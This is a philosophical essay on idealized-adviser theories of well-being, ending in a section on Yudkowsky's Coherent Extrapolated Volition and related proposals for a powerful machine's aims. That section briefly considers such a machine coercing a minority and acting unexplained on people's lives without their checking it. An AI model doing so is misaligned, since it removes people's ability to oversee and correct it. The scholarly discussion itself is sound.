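### What an option would really be like

Sobel replied in 2009 that the adviser does have a fact to get right, namely what each option would be like, including how it would feel to live it. This isn't a fact about value. In one of his examples, a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Sobel grants that she wants to marry him, but she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object. Subjectivists can therefore prefer informed desires for a reason that comes from their own theory.

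Sobel also denies that actual desires start with a better claim than idealized ones. Enoch had argued that Railton's worry about alienation concerns a person as she actually is, so it should lead to her actual desires. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and a parent who tells a child to try something because he might like it is appealing to the child's own tastes. But people do feel alienated from some of their actual desires, such as a craving they wish would go away. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch repeated that theorists who idealize rarely let all of a person's actual responses count.

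Sobel seems right that subjectivists can have their own reason to idealize. His argument is most convincing when idealization removes a desire, as in the case of the woman and her sweetheart, and less clear when idealization adds one. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any has no mistaken desire to correct. Sobel can plausibly say that pineapple suits her because she would like it if she tried it, but this answer depends on the palate she already has.

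Nora's adviser wants what she does partly because she has acquired a tenderness that Nora lacks. Sobel's argument justifies giving the adviser the facts about the years of care, but it doesn't show why the tenderness should count.

Dale Dorsey proposed another way of combining actual and idealized attitudes in work published in 2017 and discussed in Lemaire's *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016). On Dorsey's view, something is good for a person only if her actual self values it. He uses idealization only to explain what valuing is. She values a thing only if she would favor it after fully considering what it might be like, and would still favor it if her attitudes were made minimally coherent. Dorsey requires coherence because it can be unclear what someone with conflicting attitudes really values.

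On Lemaire's reading, Dorsey also requires the person to favor the thing now. An adviser could then remove things from the list of what is good for Nora but never add any. This requirement would protect Nora from the tender adviser, since she doesn't now want the years of care. It also seems to imply that pineapple isn't good for someone who has never thought of trying it, unless she already values tasty food in general.

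Dorsey's division doesn't fully answer Enoch, who could ask why valuing should depend on what a person would favor after such thorough consideration. But Sobel and Dorsey together make it hard to maintain that subjectivists have no reason to idealize at all. Their reasons support giving the adviser knowledge of the options and some coherence, but not a different temperament, so Enoch's question is still worth asking about each change separately.

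### Correcting only false beliefs

A cautious theorist might correct only the person's false beliefs. Bernard Williams used a similar standard for reasons for action. In his example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Sobel notes that Williams required only that the man have no false beliefs, not that he know everything.

This adviser is much less likely to become a stranger, because she doesn't have to experience every life open to Nora and so needn't acquire new emotional capacities or look down on ordinary lives. Williams also thought that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in having the facts right, which would give Nora a reason to welcome the corrections. If Nora falsely believes that the job is safe, her adviser will warn her about her health, and Nora will see why. The villager whose well contains an undetectable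 poison benefits too, because his adviser no longer believes that the water is safe.

However, people also go wrong by not knowing things. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, may have no beliefs at all about clear liquids. Correcting his belief that milk would help him might stop him from wanting milk without making him want anything better. A theorist could fill important gaps as well as correct errors, but would then need to say which gaps are important without appealing to what is good for the person.

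Correct beliefs may also fail to affect desire, as when the champagne drinker knows that he will be ill but still wants the champagne. And correcting a single belief can change a person a great deal. If Miserable Maud wrongly believes that pleasures come from the devil, an adviser without that belief might have little in common with her. That adviser would still have a better claim to advise Maud than the tender adviser has to advise Nora, because Maud herself wants to know where pleasures come from.

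Donald Hubin gives information an even smaller role. He relies on what a person wants for its own sake and uses information only to find the means to it. He takes disappointment at getting something as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. The man with the glass wants a pleasant drink, and he learns from the facts about petrol that drinking it won't give him one. This avoids most of the alienation, since only the person's own wants count. Enoch asks why only these desires should count. Another difficulty is that someone can want a thing for its own sake and still be disappointed because she imagined it wrongly.

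### Using actual attitudes without an adviser

Lemaire goes further and proposes that something is good for a person if and only if she actually has the right kind of favorable attitude toward it. He leaves open whether this attitude is a desire, a value or something else. He thinks a subjectivist theory should respect two principles. The first is that anything good for a person must matter to her as she actually is, or would matter to her if she considered it. The second is that anything that matters to her must count as part of her good.

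Lemaire's main example is a young man who is enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but misunderstands the career. If he could consider it properly, he would want to be a political activist instead, but he can't, and he gets annoyed when anyone tries to explain. Lemaire takes Sobel's view to imply that the political career is good for the young man and the philosophical one isn't. Dorsey's view implies that neither is good for him, because he doesn't want to be an activist and wouldn't go on wanting to be a philosopher. Lemaire thinks the philosophical career is good for him now, and that people who ignore his enthusiasm neglect part of his good.

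Lemaire also thinks that full information leaves out what is good about finding things out. People who learn about wine enjoy being surprised by wines they expected to dislike and growing out of wines they once loved. Part of what is good about a new friendship is that the friends don't yet know each other well. An adviser who knew everything from the start would have trouble appreciating this value. This is a good reason not to judge every moment of a life from one perfectly informed point of view. It resembles Sobel's worry about an adviser who can no longer value ordinary lives.

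A theory without an idealized adviser avoids any alienation from her, but it needs another way to criticize desires. Lemaire argues that a desire can make its object good and still be open to criticism, because a badly informed desire may lead to disappointment and conflicting desires can't all be satisfied. Attitudes also change, and a person's good over her lifetime combines what is good for her at each time. She can therefore ask whether acquiring different attitudes would make her life better, and weigh this against the drawbacks of changing.

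These answers handle the young man well, since his friends can take his enthusiasm seriously and still warn him that it won't last. But it is less clear that the career is good for him just because neglecting his enthusiasm would be wrong. Lemaire considers the suggestion that people should take the enthusiasm into account out of respect for him, and replies that respect would hardly require them to consider what isn't good for him. Yet respect seems to require a doctor to take a patient's refusal of treatment into account even if she thinks the refusal is bad for him.

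Lemaire's view also brings back some of the errors that idealization was meant to correct. Like strict internalism, it implies that decent treatment isn't good now for a woman who believes she deserves nothing and doesn't care how others treat her. Lemaire can say that she would be better off later if she came to want it. But he also says that a set of desires is better if it is easier to satisfy, and someone who wants very little is easy to satisfy. By the same reasoning, she might be better off if her family taught her to be content with almost nothing, provided this caused her little hardship.

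Other subjectivists without an adviser look at the person's attitudes when she has the good. For Chris Heathwood, a thing is good for her only if she still desires it when she gets it, so fame isn't good for someone who wants it today but no longer cares about it when she gets it tomorrow. Lemaire objects that people benefit from becoming confident that their desires will be satisfied, even if they never are. This is true of many hopes, but the benefit may come from being hopeful, which people also want, rather than from the thing they hope for.

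On Eden Lin's 2019 view, how good a possible life is for someone depends on the attitudes she would have in that life, so nobody has to survey all her lives at once. Pineapple is good for her in a life where she tries it and likes it, even if she doesn't want any now. Like Hawkins's requirement that a person respond to a good while she has it, Lin's view removes one kind of alienation and leaves another. Nothing would count as good for Nora in a life where it meant nothing to her, but a life in which she had come to love the years of care could be better for her than the career she now wants. The hypnotist could also produce that love, so Lin's view has the same problem as Hawkins's.

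### Letting Nora choose her adviser

Another proposal starts from the possibility that idealization may not produce a single adviser. Nora's present desires conflict, and resolving them in different ways could produce different advisers, all well informed and free of errors in reasoning. One might want her to have the career, another might want her to have the years of care, and a third might want her to work part-time so that she can do both.

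Choosing the adviser most like Nora would reduce alienation, but her present traits may partly result from mistakes, so closeness to them isn't obviously an advantage. It is also unclear how to measure closeness, since some of her concerns matter much more than others.

A vote among the advisers would avoid giving Nora's present traits special weight. However, it might not produce an answer. Suppose the three advisers rank the options like this:

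| Adviser | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Career | Part-time job | Care |
| Balanced | Part-time job | Care | Career |
| Tender | Care | Career | Part-time job |

Two of the three advisers prefer the career to the part-time job, two prefer the part-time job to the care, and two prefer the care to the career. Whatever Nora does, a majority would rather she did something else. Giving two points for each first place and one for each second place produces a tie, with three points for every option. A different set of advisers might agree more, but even a clear majority needn't matter to Nora, who could reasonably ask why the wishes of two women she doesn't want to resemble should outweigh those of one she does want to resemble.

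The most promising version lets Nora choose her own adviser. She considers her possible advisers as candidates and entrusts one with her affairs, as someone might appoint a trustee. Nora's good is then whatever the adviser she would choose wants for her. The adviser has full information and a coherent plan for Nora's life, so her advice can differ from Nora's present wishes, but she has authority only because Nora would choose her.

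Rosati allowed that several idealizations might pass her test, so Nora had to fall back on her ideals to choose among them. Letting the person choose her adviser makes that step explicit and removes much of the alienation. Nora would probably not choose the tender adviser, and nobody has to choose one who thinks they would be better off dead. Nora also can't choose an adviser who would let her drink bleach, because every candidate has already corrected her factual errors.

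Nora could still make mistakes in choosing her adviser, because she would be comparing the candidates with the same limited imagination that made her need one. She might choose the ambitious adviser because it seems impressive, or because she can't imagine what the tender one values in the years of care. A defender can say that this matters less once all the candidates are well informed and reason well, because the remaining choice is about what kind of person to be, which is Nora's to make. That is a good answer if the candidates differ only in their ideals, but a weaker one if some of them understand their options better than others in a way that Nora can't recognize.

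The proposal also depends on Nora choosing somebody. If all her possible advisers seemed remote to her, her choice would show only which one she disliked least. This may be rare, since each adviser develops from some of Nora's own desires. But she could share a starting point with an adviser and still find that adviser repellent, as former political allies often find each other.

### When each version endorses the next

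Nora could also approach her adviser in small steps, with each version of her approving of the next. Suppose A is Nora now. She often loses arguments at work because she misjudges people, so she would like to understand them better. B understands people well, notices how often they are hurt, and would like to care about it more. C does care, and has become tender enough to want A to learn to give the years of care.

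A can approve of becoming B, and B of becoming C, even though A is horrified by C. These reactions are consistent because A judges B by A's concerns, while B judges C by B's concerns, some of which A doesn't share. So approval at each step doesn't guarantee that A would approve of the whole process, just as an unbroken chain of psychological continuity doesn't guarantee much direct connectedness between its ends.

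Whether A has reason to listen to C depends on why A rejects C. Suppose A thinks that tender people can't keep a demanding job, and B has learned that they can. Then A's objection rests on a factual mistake, and she has a reason to listen because she cares about the job. C may also know things that A would want to know whatever she thinks of C's feelings, such as how long the care is likely to last. A should take that information as seriously as she would if it came from a doctor.

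But suppose A has all the relevant facts and still doesn't want to be tender. B approves of C because of a concern that A lacks. A wanted B's understanding of people in order to win arguments, which doesn't commit her to letting B choose her aims. So C's desire that she learn to give the care seems to give A no reason to do so. If A had instead approved of B because she wanted a more perceptive person to decide what she should become, she would have given B some authority over the next step, although she might still withdraw it when she saw the result.

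Shemmer helps explain the difference by requiring that an adviser recommend only what the actual person could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. The person needn't understand the justification herself, as long as someone she could reasonably trust would understand it. This allows for expert advice, so Nora can follow her doctor's instructions without understanding the medical reasoning.

When B vouches for C, A has reason to trust B about what people feel, but not yet about how much those feelings should matter to her. The requirement works better if trust has to concern the point in dispute, because if A could trust B about everything, any recommendation could pass through a long enough chain of trusted intermediaries. The step from B to C may also resemble Shemmer's religious conversion, since B could have understood people's feelings just as well without wanting to care about them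 more.

Giving A a veto over the whole process would prevent it from ending in someone she rejects, but it would also let her block the correction of her own mistakes. The woman who thinks she deserves nothing might approve of becoming slightly more confident, yet be disgusted by the self-respecting woman she would become after several steps. Many people would hope that she would listen to that woman anyway. One reason is that her low opinion of herself may depend on falsehoods, such as what her parents told her about her abilities. If it doesn't depend on falsehoods, those who want to override her veto have to assume that self-respect is good for her whatever she thinks, which a full-information account can't do.

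Because B and C are imaginary, Nora can consider B's advice and use what B knows about people without becoming B or going any further. A real person, by contrast, may have reason to avoid one change if she expects it to lead to another, as someone might refuse a drink because she knows she will then want several more.

### Changes that come from outside

Small steps don't guarantee that the changes are the person's own. A hypnotist could also change Nora gradually, by giving each version of her a wish for the next change. Rosati's worry about arbitrary alteration is partly that Nora may be responding to traits that idealization has simply given her. A natural way to exclude such traits is to accept only changes that arise from her existing desires and values, and to be suspicious of changes with an outside cause.

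Several philosophers have been similarly wary of outside influence. Williams distinguished between helping someone reason from her own motives and something closer to converting her. In 1973, Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who forms few interests of her own and puts her husband's ahead of them. Hill thought she lacked a kind of self-respect. In 2022, Farbod Akhlaghi argued that people have a duty not to interfere uninvited when friends face choices that will transform them, such as whether to become parents, because people should shape their own lives.

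The opposite view is that changes prompted from outside need no more scrutiny than changes from within, partly because the two are hard to tell apart. Many of the values that feel most like someone's own came from her parents or culture before she was old enough to notice. A friend's remark in adulthood may only bring out something she has felt for years. Adults also change each other through love and friendship, and someone who guarded against all these changes would miss much of what makes the relationships valuable. Hill's deferential wife might need more outside influence, from friends who value her and can show her other ways to live.

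On this view, people should ask whether a change is good, whatever its source. That seems sensible for someone deciding whether to spend time with a new friend. It is also a reason not to reject the tender adviser merely because something outside Nora's present desires made the adviser tender. All new information comes from outside those desires, including the news that the job would ruin Nora's health.

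But full-information theorists can't answer Rosati this way. That answer would assume what their account is meant to define, as does Beaulieu's claim that the changes are beneficial. To exclude the hypnotist, they need a test that doesn't depend on where the change came from or whether the result is good for her.

A better test may be whether the change responds to something the person could recognize as relevant. A brain tumor that makes someone cruel is inside her, but she didn't become cruel because she learned anything. A friend who persuades her that she has been unfair is outside her, but can point to what she did. If Nora became tender because she understood her relative's suffering, she could explain the change in a way she couldn't if hypnosis had caused it, even if the tenderness felt the same.

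This test distinguishes the tender adviser from the hypnotist's victim, but it doesn't give the tender adviser authority over Nora as she is now. Nora can accept her adviser's explanation and still deny that the suffering should change what she wants for herself. To answer her, a full-information theorist would have to connect the suffering to something Nora already cares about, such as being loyal to her relative or not being callous. If there is no such connection, Nora may have no reason to be moved by the suffering, even if her adviser's explanation is true.

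## Machines that extrapolate a person's wishes, proposals from 2004 to 2021

Philosophers use the idealized adviser to explain what makes something good for a person. AI researchers have proposed using the same idea to choose an aim for a machine powerful enough to reshape people's lives. People's stated wishes often rest on mistakes, and any list of good things that the machine's builders wrote themselves would probably leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act on that.

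Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after changes such as learning this fact. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humankind would want after such changes, to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree.

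### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky described the changes in one long sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause. Some clauses keep the adviser close to the actual person, and others move the adviser further away.

The machine works out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster." Knowing more includes knowing what is in Fred's boxes and, if the job would ruin Nora's health, knowing that too. Thinking faster includes thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough. Neither phrase mentions temperament. But if knowing more includes knowing vividly what Nora's relative is going through, it could make her adviser tender, just as full information could.

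The next clause concerns what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were." Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and that Fred claims to be protecting others. The machine looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

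This clause partly answers Rosati, because it changes a person's character only in ways she wishes for. Nora sees no merit in tenderness, so the clause doesn't make her adviser tender. If she had long wished to be kinder, her adviser would be kinder, and Nora would have a reason to listen. Rosati's two-tier internalism gives the same answers.

But the protection depends on which version of Nora does the wishing. Yudkowsky expects Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred to become stronger as the machine extrapolates him over many years. If Nora's adviser first learned what the relative suffers, she might then wish to be tender, and under the clause she would become tender. Using only Nora's present wishes would prevent this, but it would also let Miserable Maud's adviser become as strict as Maud now hopes to be. Yudkowsky knew that the order of the steps could matter. He was willing to let the machine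 try a different order if the first produced no agreement among people, but the order it settled on might still not suit Nora.

Yudkowsky also asked what people would want if they "had grown up farther together." He wanted the machine to include the social influences that make people nicer, rather than predict who someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. This clause brings back the problem of alienation, because Nora's adviser could become tender through decades of influence from kind friends, whether or not Nora wants that now. Yudkowsky allowed that people's extrapolated wishes might exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trashy television, but Nora may not share the standard behind those exclusions.

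The machine should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges." Railton had to hope that people would end up with the same desires whatever order they learned things in, but Yudkowsky only needs the machine to detect when they wouldn't. He calls this unpredictability "spread," and where spread is high, the machine should leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. If some likely extrapolations made Nora tender and others made her more ambitious, the machine would leave the choice between the career and the care to her. This may be her best protection, but it fails if every likely extrapolation makes her tender, because her adviser would then be entirely predictable and still have feelings she didn't want.

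People's wishes also have to "cohere rather than interfere" with one another. Yudkowsky thought a strong and settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a confused one held by 60 percent, so the rule isn't a majority vote. Still, the improved selves of strangers could help decide what happens to Nora. When a correspondent worried that the machine might coerce a minority, Yudkowsky agreed that nothing in the design ruled it out. He thought the programmers could rule it out only by imposing their own views on everybody. He hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would favor a few background rules that left individuals to manage the details of their lives.

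Of Yudkowsky's clauses, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is the closest to Rosati's requirement. Under it, the machine determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count toward his volition before it determines what that volition is. Nora could use this to exclude a tenderness she doesn't want. Rosati, though, specified that the actual person answers such questions when she is calm, awake and thinking clearly. Yudkowsky asks for a procedure that is consistent under reflection, but doesn't specify how much reflection comes first.

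Yudkowsky insists that the process begin with the person as she is. She can't find out what wisdom is by asking what she would call wisdom if she were wiser, because "wiser" already depends on what wisdom is. She can instead ask what she would call wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting self the same question. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self." This is the chain in which each version of Nora approves of the next, and it has the same weakness, because the last version may be someone the first would reject. Yudkowsky adds that the machine should keep track of how far the extrapolation has moved from the current self.

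### Measuring the distance

Yudkowsky calls this distance, and he intended it as a provisional measure. An extrapolated wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible.

Nora's case has no clear place on this scale, which measures how hard a wish is to explain. She understands what the tender adviser wants and why, so the distance isn't long, but she still disagrees after hearing the explanation, so it isn't short. It might be medium if years of education and argument would make her tender, because the advice would then seem obvious to her. But that would be because she had changed, and someone under hypnosis may also find his new desires obvious.

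In ordinary life, Yudkowsky would take Nora's side. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." This is because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. He thinks different precautions apply to machines, presumably because a machine could predict better and needn't share the urge to interfere. These are good reasons to trust a machine's prediction of what a tender Nora would want, but Nora could accept the prediction and still ask why it should affect her life.

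Yudkowsky suggested a safeguard that would help Nora, under which distance weakens a recommendation much faster than it weakens a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Under this rule, the tender adviser could do little to push Nora into the years of care, although she might still warn her against something else. But when there are only two options, warning Nora off the career amounts to recommending the care. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky made the rule optional, because he feared that such rules would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design.

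He was more cautious about wishes that nobody could understand. He could imagine handing the world over to them, but he would want a reason that people could understand. Shemmer similarly holds that people can follow advice they don't understand if they can reasonably trust someone who does.

Yudkowsky also describes what can go wrong when the extrapolation stays too close to the actual person. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into an extremely capable infant. If the machine did the same for someone with Alzheimer's disease, it might find no wish to be rescued. This was one reason he wanted to extrapolate the wishes of humankind as a whole. These cases are a fair objection to the view that an adviser needs only to be loyal to a person's present concerns. But Nora is an adult with settled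 views, and her adviser could respect them without any such result.

Yudkowsky was also reluctant to let people veto the results of extrapolating their wishes. An American in 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have found much of it horrifying, and Yudkowsky thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Still, he considered appointing a "Last Judge," a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The Last Judge would decide whether to accept the outcome, as Nora does with her adviser's verdict, but on behalf of everybody.

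### The adviser as evidence

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, published by crazy88 and a co-author in 2012 and revised in 2013, considers whether the objections to idealized advisers also apply to CEV. They reasoned that a machine might have to work out what each individual would want, which they called personal CEV, before it could find out where humankind agrees. They used Rosati's name for the theories, "Ideal Advisor theories", but answered Sobel's objections and didn't discuss Rosati's argument about authority.

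They distinguish an idealized agent from an extrapolated one. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as knowing every truth of logic, however she came to have them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would become after particular changes or experiences, and she needn't be perfect in any way. A Nora who simply knows everything is idealized, while a Nora who has spent ten years reading is extrapolated. CEV relies on extrapolation, as does Railton's proposal to reach A+ by small corrections. Extrapolation gives the adviser a history that begins with the actual person, which makes it easier to say where her new concerns came from. But Nora can know exactly how an adviser became tender and still be unmoved.

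According to crazy88 and the co-author, personal CEV also serves a different purpose from the philosophers' theories. Those theories define what is good for a person, so one wrong result may refute them. Personal CEV is a technique for finding out what is good for her, accurately enough for a machine to decide what sort of more powerful machine to build. Like a thermometer, it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, and it doesn't determine what it measures.

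If the adviser's wants are only evidence of what is good for a person, Rosati's argument doesn't apply in its original form. She argued that an adviser's wanting something need not in itself matter to the actual person, so it can't be what makes the thing good for her. Someone who uses the adviser as evidence can agree. A patient need not care about a thermometer reading for its own sake, but he has reason to pay attention to it because it is connected to his health. Similarly, the adviser's wants must be connected to Nora's good to be evidence of it, and whether they are depends on what her good is.

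If caring for others is good for people whatever they want, the adviser's tenderness might make her wishes more reliable evidence of what is good for Nora. But Rosati thinks something can be good for Nora only if Nora, when thinking clearly, would care about her adviser's wish for it. If that is right, the tenderness makes the adviser's wishes less reliable, because it leads her to want things that don't meet this condition. The machine's builders therefore can't avoid the philosophers' question by calling the adviser evidence, because they need some idea of what a person's good is before they can tell whether a change of character has made her wishes more or less reliable.

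Some invented numbers show how much the change could matter. Suppose the machine begins with a 30 percent probability that the years of care would be better for Nora than the career. The tender adviser would recommend the care 95 percent of the time if it were better, but her tenderness would lead her to recommend it 90 percent of the time even if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability after she recommends the care:

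0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

Her advice has changed almost nothing. Now suppose the machine gives a 30 percent probability that the job would ruin Nora's health. An adviser with the medical facts would warn Nora 95 percent of the time if the job would ruin her health and 5 percent of the time if it wouldn't, so a warning from this adviser raises the probability to about 89 percent. Even the tender adviser would be more informative if she recommended the career, because that would go against her inclination. The probability that the care is better would then fall from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

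So Rosati's objection still applies to an adviser used as evidence, but as a doubt about the adviser's reliability. The builders can reduce this doubt by correcting for the effects of the adviser's new traits, as Railton hoped to do with a theory of how idealization disturbs the mind. Enoch's argument rules out this correction if the adviser's wants are what make things good for Nora.

Yudkowsky himself seems to hold a view of that kind about what is right. In 2004, he wrote that he could only take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer." Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion article to his later account of CEV, defines what is right in terms of the result of extrapolating one's present way of making decisions. This is a theory of rightness, so it doesn't by itself imply anything about a person's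 good. But anyone who extended it to a person's good would face Enoch's challenge, and Rosati's argument would apply in full.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He meant the machine's estimate for humankind, which might not match any individual's best judgment. But he thought it would be silly for a person to argue with her own volition, because she would be opposing the position she would otherwise have reached. Nora can reply that she won't reach that position, because her adviser results from changes that won't happen to her, some of which she wouldn't choose.

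A machine could do harm even without authority. Yudkowsky thought a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help." This would spare Nora lectures from an improved self. But if the machine changed her circumstances without explanation, she couldn't check whether it was acting on concerns she recognized. An adviser she can ignore may be less alienating than a silent helper with tastes she doesn't share.

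### A parliament of simulated selves

Three of the objections that crazy88 and the co-author take from Sobel concern how an adviser could compare many lives. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different informed self for each moment, and these selves may disagree. Sobel also argued that some lives have to be lived before anyone can evaluate them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. One possible fix is for the adviser to live each life in turn, losing her memory after each one and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, so the adviser might judge it badly, and that the process might drive her insane.

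The proposed solution is a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine simulates many versions of Nora, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them as members, who trade support and vote on what should happen. Nobody has to live every life or lose her memory, and voting combines the members' views. crazy88 and the co-author grant that no member could compare her life with all the others. They also warn of "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible selves are insane, and mention that detailed simulations might have moral claims. They concede that Sobel's worry about an adviser who thinks the person better off dead may still apply.

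They say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had decided, and Nora probably would too. If ninety of a hundred simulated Noras had chosen the career and regretted it, she would want to know why. She would learn more from their reasons than from the vote. She would learn something about the job if they regretted it because it had ruined their health, but if they regretted it after all becoming tender, she might learn only which paths the machine had simulated.

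Trading benefits members who care intensely about one thing, because they can give up influence on other matters to get it. On Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky presents this as an advantage for humankind, because a small group that cared strongly about animals could protect them from a majority with little interest in hurting them. In Nora's parliament, trading could give the tender members extra influence because they feel more strongly about the relative. The strength of that feeling may result from the extrapolation, and Nora is no more obliged to share it than to share the tenderness.

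In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a more serious criticism from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail, which gives great power to anyone who really wants to harm the others. Suppose that ninety-nine of Nora's hundred possible selves agree on a life that each values at 1, and the other wants her to have a life they would value at −100. If negotiations failed, each of the ninety-nine could expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. They would do better to accept any outcome worth 0 to them, so the hostile self could demand nearly everything in return for not harming her. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. Such a self may be rare among one person's possible selves, but idealization might produce one, as in Shemmer's example of an informed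 self who is disgusted by his counterpart's desires.

### Yudkowsky's replies to Sobel

Yudkowsky replied in the post's comments. He wanted a procedure that a computer could at least approximate, and compared the problem to chess, where telling a program to make good moves is useless unless the programmer can say how to recognize one. For CEV, the machine would model how a person makes decisions, separate her values from her beliefs about the world, and replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones. The model would then choose water over bleach. This is close to correcting only false beliefs, and it would give Nora an adviser with her own temperament. Yudkowsky admitted that an accurate model of a human being would be very messy. For instance, knowing that somebody is in pain may partly consist of minding it, in which case the machine couldn't replace the belief without also changing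 the value.

He also rejected the assumption that the right judgment of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he didn't want the machine to treat the strength of that future craving as a reason to give him heroin now. He wanted it to model how he would judge possible lives by his present values, including how he would judge acquiring and satisfying new desires.

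This is the most useful reply to alienation in the exchange, although Yudkowsky was answering Sobel. The machine can predict that Nora would love the work after a year at the bedside without loving it itself. It then checks whether Nora, as she is, would value coming to love the work, and finds that she wouldn't. The same test excludes the hypnotist, because most people don't want someone to implant desires in them, and allows pineapple, because most people like discovering new pleasures. Hawkins and Lin had trouble excluding the hypnotist because they look at how a person responds once she has a good.

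The reply creates a problem for the woman who believes she deserves nothing. Judging by her present values, she may condemn the self-respect she would develop, even if she would be glad of it for the rest of her life. If Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived before anyone can evaluate them, she may also misjudge a life that the machine has described to her accurately. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had shifted part of the problem rather than solved it. The machine still needs some equivalent of a person's care for her own future selves, and he didn't explain how to provide this without making the machine feel those selves' desires.

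Yudkowsky also suggested that Sobel's adviser is too averse to losses. He added that the adviser should have an accurate model of the actual person, and so know how much joy a small improvement would bring her. But removing the aversion may also remove something the actual person values. Someone may cling to her childhood home because it is hers, and an adviser who weighed every house impartially would have lost that attachment.

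The commenter who wanted to raise the actual person to the adviser's level argued that this must always be possible, since a machine that had created the adviser could repeat the process on the original. However, predicting what a changed Nora would want is much easier than safely changing her. Even if the machine could change her safely, the improved Nora's gratitude would itself be a result of the process. Yudkowsky's own test is whether the present Nora would value the change.

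Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital stays close to this. It lists three main directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge together with some self-control. It doesn't list new feelings, although he notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In one of his examples, giving a vegetarian pepperoni pizza wouldn't be helping her, even though she would enjoy the taste more than that of any other kind. He also says that CEV is far too difficult to be the goal of the first advanced AI.

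### The galaxy-sized self

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) is about the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. The view covers everything she has reason to value, including other people's good, so it is broader than a theory of her own well-being. Carlsmith had treated it as roughly his best guess about value, but he doubted that it could give anyone an authoritative standard.

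The process would be easy to choose if people had their goals written inside them. Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy whose instruction to maximize paperclips is stored in a particular place. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the instruction was still there. People instead have a jumble of desires, habits and beliefs. According to the theory, a person's true values are whatever emerges from the process, so nobody can test the process by checking that it has preserved her values.

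Carlsmith thinks a fully informed self would be much stranger than philosophers usually suppose, so he imagines his own with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concepts for. It tells him that this something is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the galaxy-sized self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether this self has discovered something precious or simply become an alien.

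Nora understands what her tender adviser values, but Carlsmith, in his own case, doesn't understand what his galaxy-sized self values, so he can't appeal to a shared concern or ask for a justification he could follow. Yudkowsky placed this kind of wish at a long distance. His rule about warnings doesn't settle the case, because the galaxy-sized self is both warning Carlsmith against the puppies and recommending the patterns.

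Carlsmith considers the idea that such a being couldn't be him, but doubts that this matters. A theory could base what is valuable for him on the wants of a being who was only psychologically continuous with him. But continuity alone gives him no more reason to listen to that being than it gave Nora.

He finds the same difficulty in more ordinary changes. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. A rule of distrusting any influence that could have persuaded him of anything, whatever its content, would also cast doubt on people's attachment to their hometowns, since they would have loved a different town just as well. The rule might also fail to exclude the novel, which may work only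 because of what is in it.

### Choosing the process

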